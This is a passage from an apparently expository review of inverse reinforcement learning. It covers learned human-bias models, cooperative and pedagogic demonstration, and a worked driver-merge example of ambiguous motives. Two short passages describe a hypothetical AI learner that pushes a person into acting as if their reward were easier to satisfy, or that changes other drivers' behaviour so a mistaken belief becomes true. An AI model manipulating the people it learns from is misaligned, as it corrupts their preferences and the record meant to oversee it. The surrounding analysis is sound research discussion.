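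| Network, learned with no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Near-exact calculation, assumes optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the biases beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues conclude that using a neural network as the planner reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. For an optimal demonstrator, the near-exact calculation earned 98% of the maximum reward, while the learned planners earned between 86% and 89%. Their conclusion fits the results for demonstrators without noise. With noisy demonstrators, however, the near-exact calculation did far worse than either learned planner because it wrongly assumed the demonstrators were optimal.

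The network with no starting point shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. It predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions in new mazes, compared with 64% for the network that started from optimality, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Those rewards earned the same percentage for every demonstrator, which suggests that they hardly depended on which demonstrator's behaviour the network was given.

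Later research has clarified what better models of bias could achieve, but it has not made them easy to learn. *Human irrationality* used exact models of each bias, so its results show the possible gain without the errors of a neural planner. Hong and colleagues' bounds, which hold in restricted settings, suggest that partial improvements are worthwhile.

### When the person knows a machine is learning

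People may behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameter θ that determines it.

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever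 θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, although for a person who ignored the robot, this would be a best choice only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, while one designed to teach also visited a second good area. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot performed better after the teaching demonstrations than after the expert ones, even though it interpreted them as ordinary near-optimal behaviour. This misinterpretation did not cause problems here because the teacher had chosen the demonstrations to suit this robot.

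*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made larger versions of the game solvable and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. In its solutions, the person teaches and the robot interprets the behaviour as teaching, which gives the person a higher reward.

The opposite mistake is to interpret ordinary behaviour as teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that has to infer whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, an ordinary person walks on the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. The robot starts from even odds and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes ordinary behaviour, it assigns a probability of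 1/3 to grass being allowed. If it assumes teaching, it concludes that grass is certainly forbidden, which may be wrong if the person was not teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove that expecting teaching from an ordinary person is never better than the reverse mistake. Let U be the payoff that person and robot share:

U(teacher, robot expecting teaching) ≥ U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(ordinary person, literal robot) ≥ U(ordinary person, robot expecting teaching).

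The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as an ordinary person does. The proof requires a shared payoff, so it does not cover a bidder who knows that a rival is learning and wants to mislead it.

They then used data from 60 people who had moved through grids where tiles of each colour were either safe or cost points. Some people only collected points for themselves. Others knew a learner would see their route and also earned the learner's points. The literal robot inferred the rewards more accurately in both groups, although its lead was not statistically significant for the people who were trying to teach. The teaching model fitted only 70% of those people better than the ordinary model did. In simulations, such a mixture reduced accuracy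 to 90% for the robot that expected teaching and hardly affected the literal robot. This explains only part of the difference between the two robots.

A model that predicted the would-be teachers better did not improve the inference either. Milli and Dragan construct an example in which one model makes nine observations four times as probable as another does, but gives their true hidden causes a joint probability of 12.5%, compared with 14.8% under the other model. An observer who chooses a model by how well it predicts behaviour may therefore choose the worse one for inferring rewards.

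Many interactions are neither fully cooperative nor fully competitive. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, let the learner and the person have any two rewards, as with a car and a pedestrian crossing an intersection towards different destinations. The learner acts, records the person's responses, and looks for the reward that makes those responses most likely. It then adjusts its behaviour to earn more of its own reward, and repeats the process. Mao and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges, but the inference still assumes that the person's behaviour follows from the two rewards in a known way, which would be false if the pedestrian misjudged the car.

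A learner that interacts with people can also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that can push a person into acting as if they had a different reward. If that reward is easy to satisfy, pushing the person this way may raise the system's expected reward, even when the system assigns a low probability to that reward being the person's real one.

### Two drivers at a merge

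Suppose a driver on a main road meets cars that want to merge in front of her. If she keeps going, she gains 1 when the other car waits and loses c when it pushes in. If she yields, she gets w, the value she places on letting the other driver in. If she expects the other car to push in with probability b, the advantage of yielding is

w + bc − (1 − b).

Other cars actually push in 5% of the time. The driver yields in 73% of merges, which at temperature 1 means yielding has an advantage of 1. At least three explanations fit this behavior. The last two columns show how often she would yield if someone convinced her of the real rate, or if the other car made it clear it would wait.

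| Explanation | w | c | b | Yields if she knows the real rate | Yields if the other car clearly waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 1.45 | 10 | 5% | 73% | 61% |
| Fear | 0 | 39 | 5% | 73% | 27% |
| Wrong belief | 0 | 10 | 18% | 39% | 27% |

Suppose the observer's prior is 50% courtesy, 30% fear and 20% wrong belief. All three explanations predict the recorded behaviour equally well, so these probabilities stay the same however many ordinary merges the observer sees.

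But the observer's other assumptions can change these probabilities. Assuming Nash equilibrium or quantal response equilibrium, in which players predict each other correctly, rules out the wrong belief and raises the probability of courtesy to 62.5%, even though models of limited reasoning often fit human play better. Assuming a reward function that includes only the driver's own time and safety rules out courtesy, leaving fear at 60% and wrong belief at 40%. An observer who makes both assumptions becomes certain that the driver is afraid.

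A system that drives for her and knows the real rate would act differently under each explanation. If it infers courtesy, it yields even to a car that is clearly waiting. If it infers fear, it yields in ordinary merges but not to a waiting car, and it treats collisions as almost four times as bad in all its other decisions. If it infers a wrong belief, it keeps going, because yielding leaves her 0.45 worse off on average. If she is actually afraid, keeping going would leave her 1 worse off per merge by her own values.

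The system might instead control the merging car. If it interprets her yielding as courtesy, it may push in more often, exposing a frightened driver to the risk she was trying to avoid. If enough cars did this to raise the real rate from 5% to 18%, the mistaken belief would become true, and later records would not show that it had been wrong.

### What each remedy assumes

**Varied games.** Suppose the observer sees ten merges in which the other car clearly waits, and the driver yields in three. The probability of courtesy falls from 50% to about 12%. Fear remains 1.5 times as likely as a wrong belief, as in the prior, because both predict the same behaviour here. Telling the driver the real rate would distinguish them. Both tests assume that her reward and her way of choosing stay the same across situations, and that she believes what she is told. Skalse and Abate cite a similar single-agent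 result, in which combining several environments makes the reward less ambiguous when the type of noisy behaviour is assumed. Variety would not help if the planner could be anything, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every situation and still cannot identify the reward.

A researcher could put the driver in a simulator, charge her a fixed amount for each collision, and use her choices to estimate her biases. Shah and colleagues take this approach in the version of their method with known rewards. It assumes that she plans the same way on the road. They call this assumption strong because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. The same fine may also matter more to one driver than to another, so equal fines do not make their stakes comparable.

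**Keeping every explanation.** A system can act on all the remaining explanations instead of choosing one. With the original prior, yielding in an ordinary merge has an expected advantage of 0.71. Yielding loses 0.45 if the driver has a wrong belief, whereas continuing loses 1 if she is courteous or afraid, so yielding is both safer and better on average. But considering several explanations protects her only if the true one is on the list. A system that considered only courtesy and fear would be certain that she was right to yield. A list with every possible planner would include the true explanation, but also every possible reward, so it would give no guidance.

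**Questions.** Answers are also behaviour, so the observer needs a model of how people answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values change with the order of the questions. The driver may also report courtesy when her motive is fear, because courtesy is more flattering. Asking her how often she expects cars to push in may be more useful. If she says 18%, the observer can compare this with the recorded 5%, and she does not have to recognise her own mistake. This assumes that she can report the belief she acts on. If she knows that her answers will train a car, she may also exaggerate the danger to make it more careful.

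**Missing observations.** A decision can look like a mistake when the record omits something the person saw. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the record omits blood pressure, an observer who assumes noisy choice at temperature 1 will conclude that B is better by 1.1 for every patient, and that a quarter of the decisions were errors.

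Benac and colleagues' method first finds the reward that best explains the recorded data. It then looks for the smallest adjustments to that reward, one set per patient, that make the doctors' decisions look close to optimal. The size of the adjustments indicates how much information might be missing, but not what that information was. The researchers tested the method on simulated navigation, a cancer-treatment simulator and intensive-care records.

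An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had, and Skalse and Abate cite work showing that this error can have catastrophic effects on the inference. For example, a driver who did not change lanes to make room may have been blocked by a car that the record does not show.

Similarly, the driver who seems to overestimate the danger may have seen the other cars accelerate, and 18% may have been the right estimate for those merges. Better recording would settle whether the driver misjudged the danger, but Benac and colleagues' method would not, because it assumes that decision-makers are experts and so would attribute even a real misjudgement to missing information.
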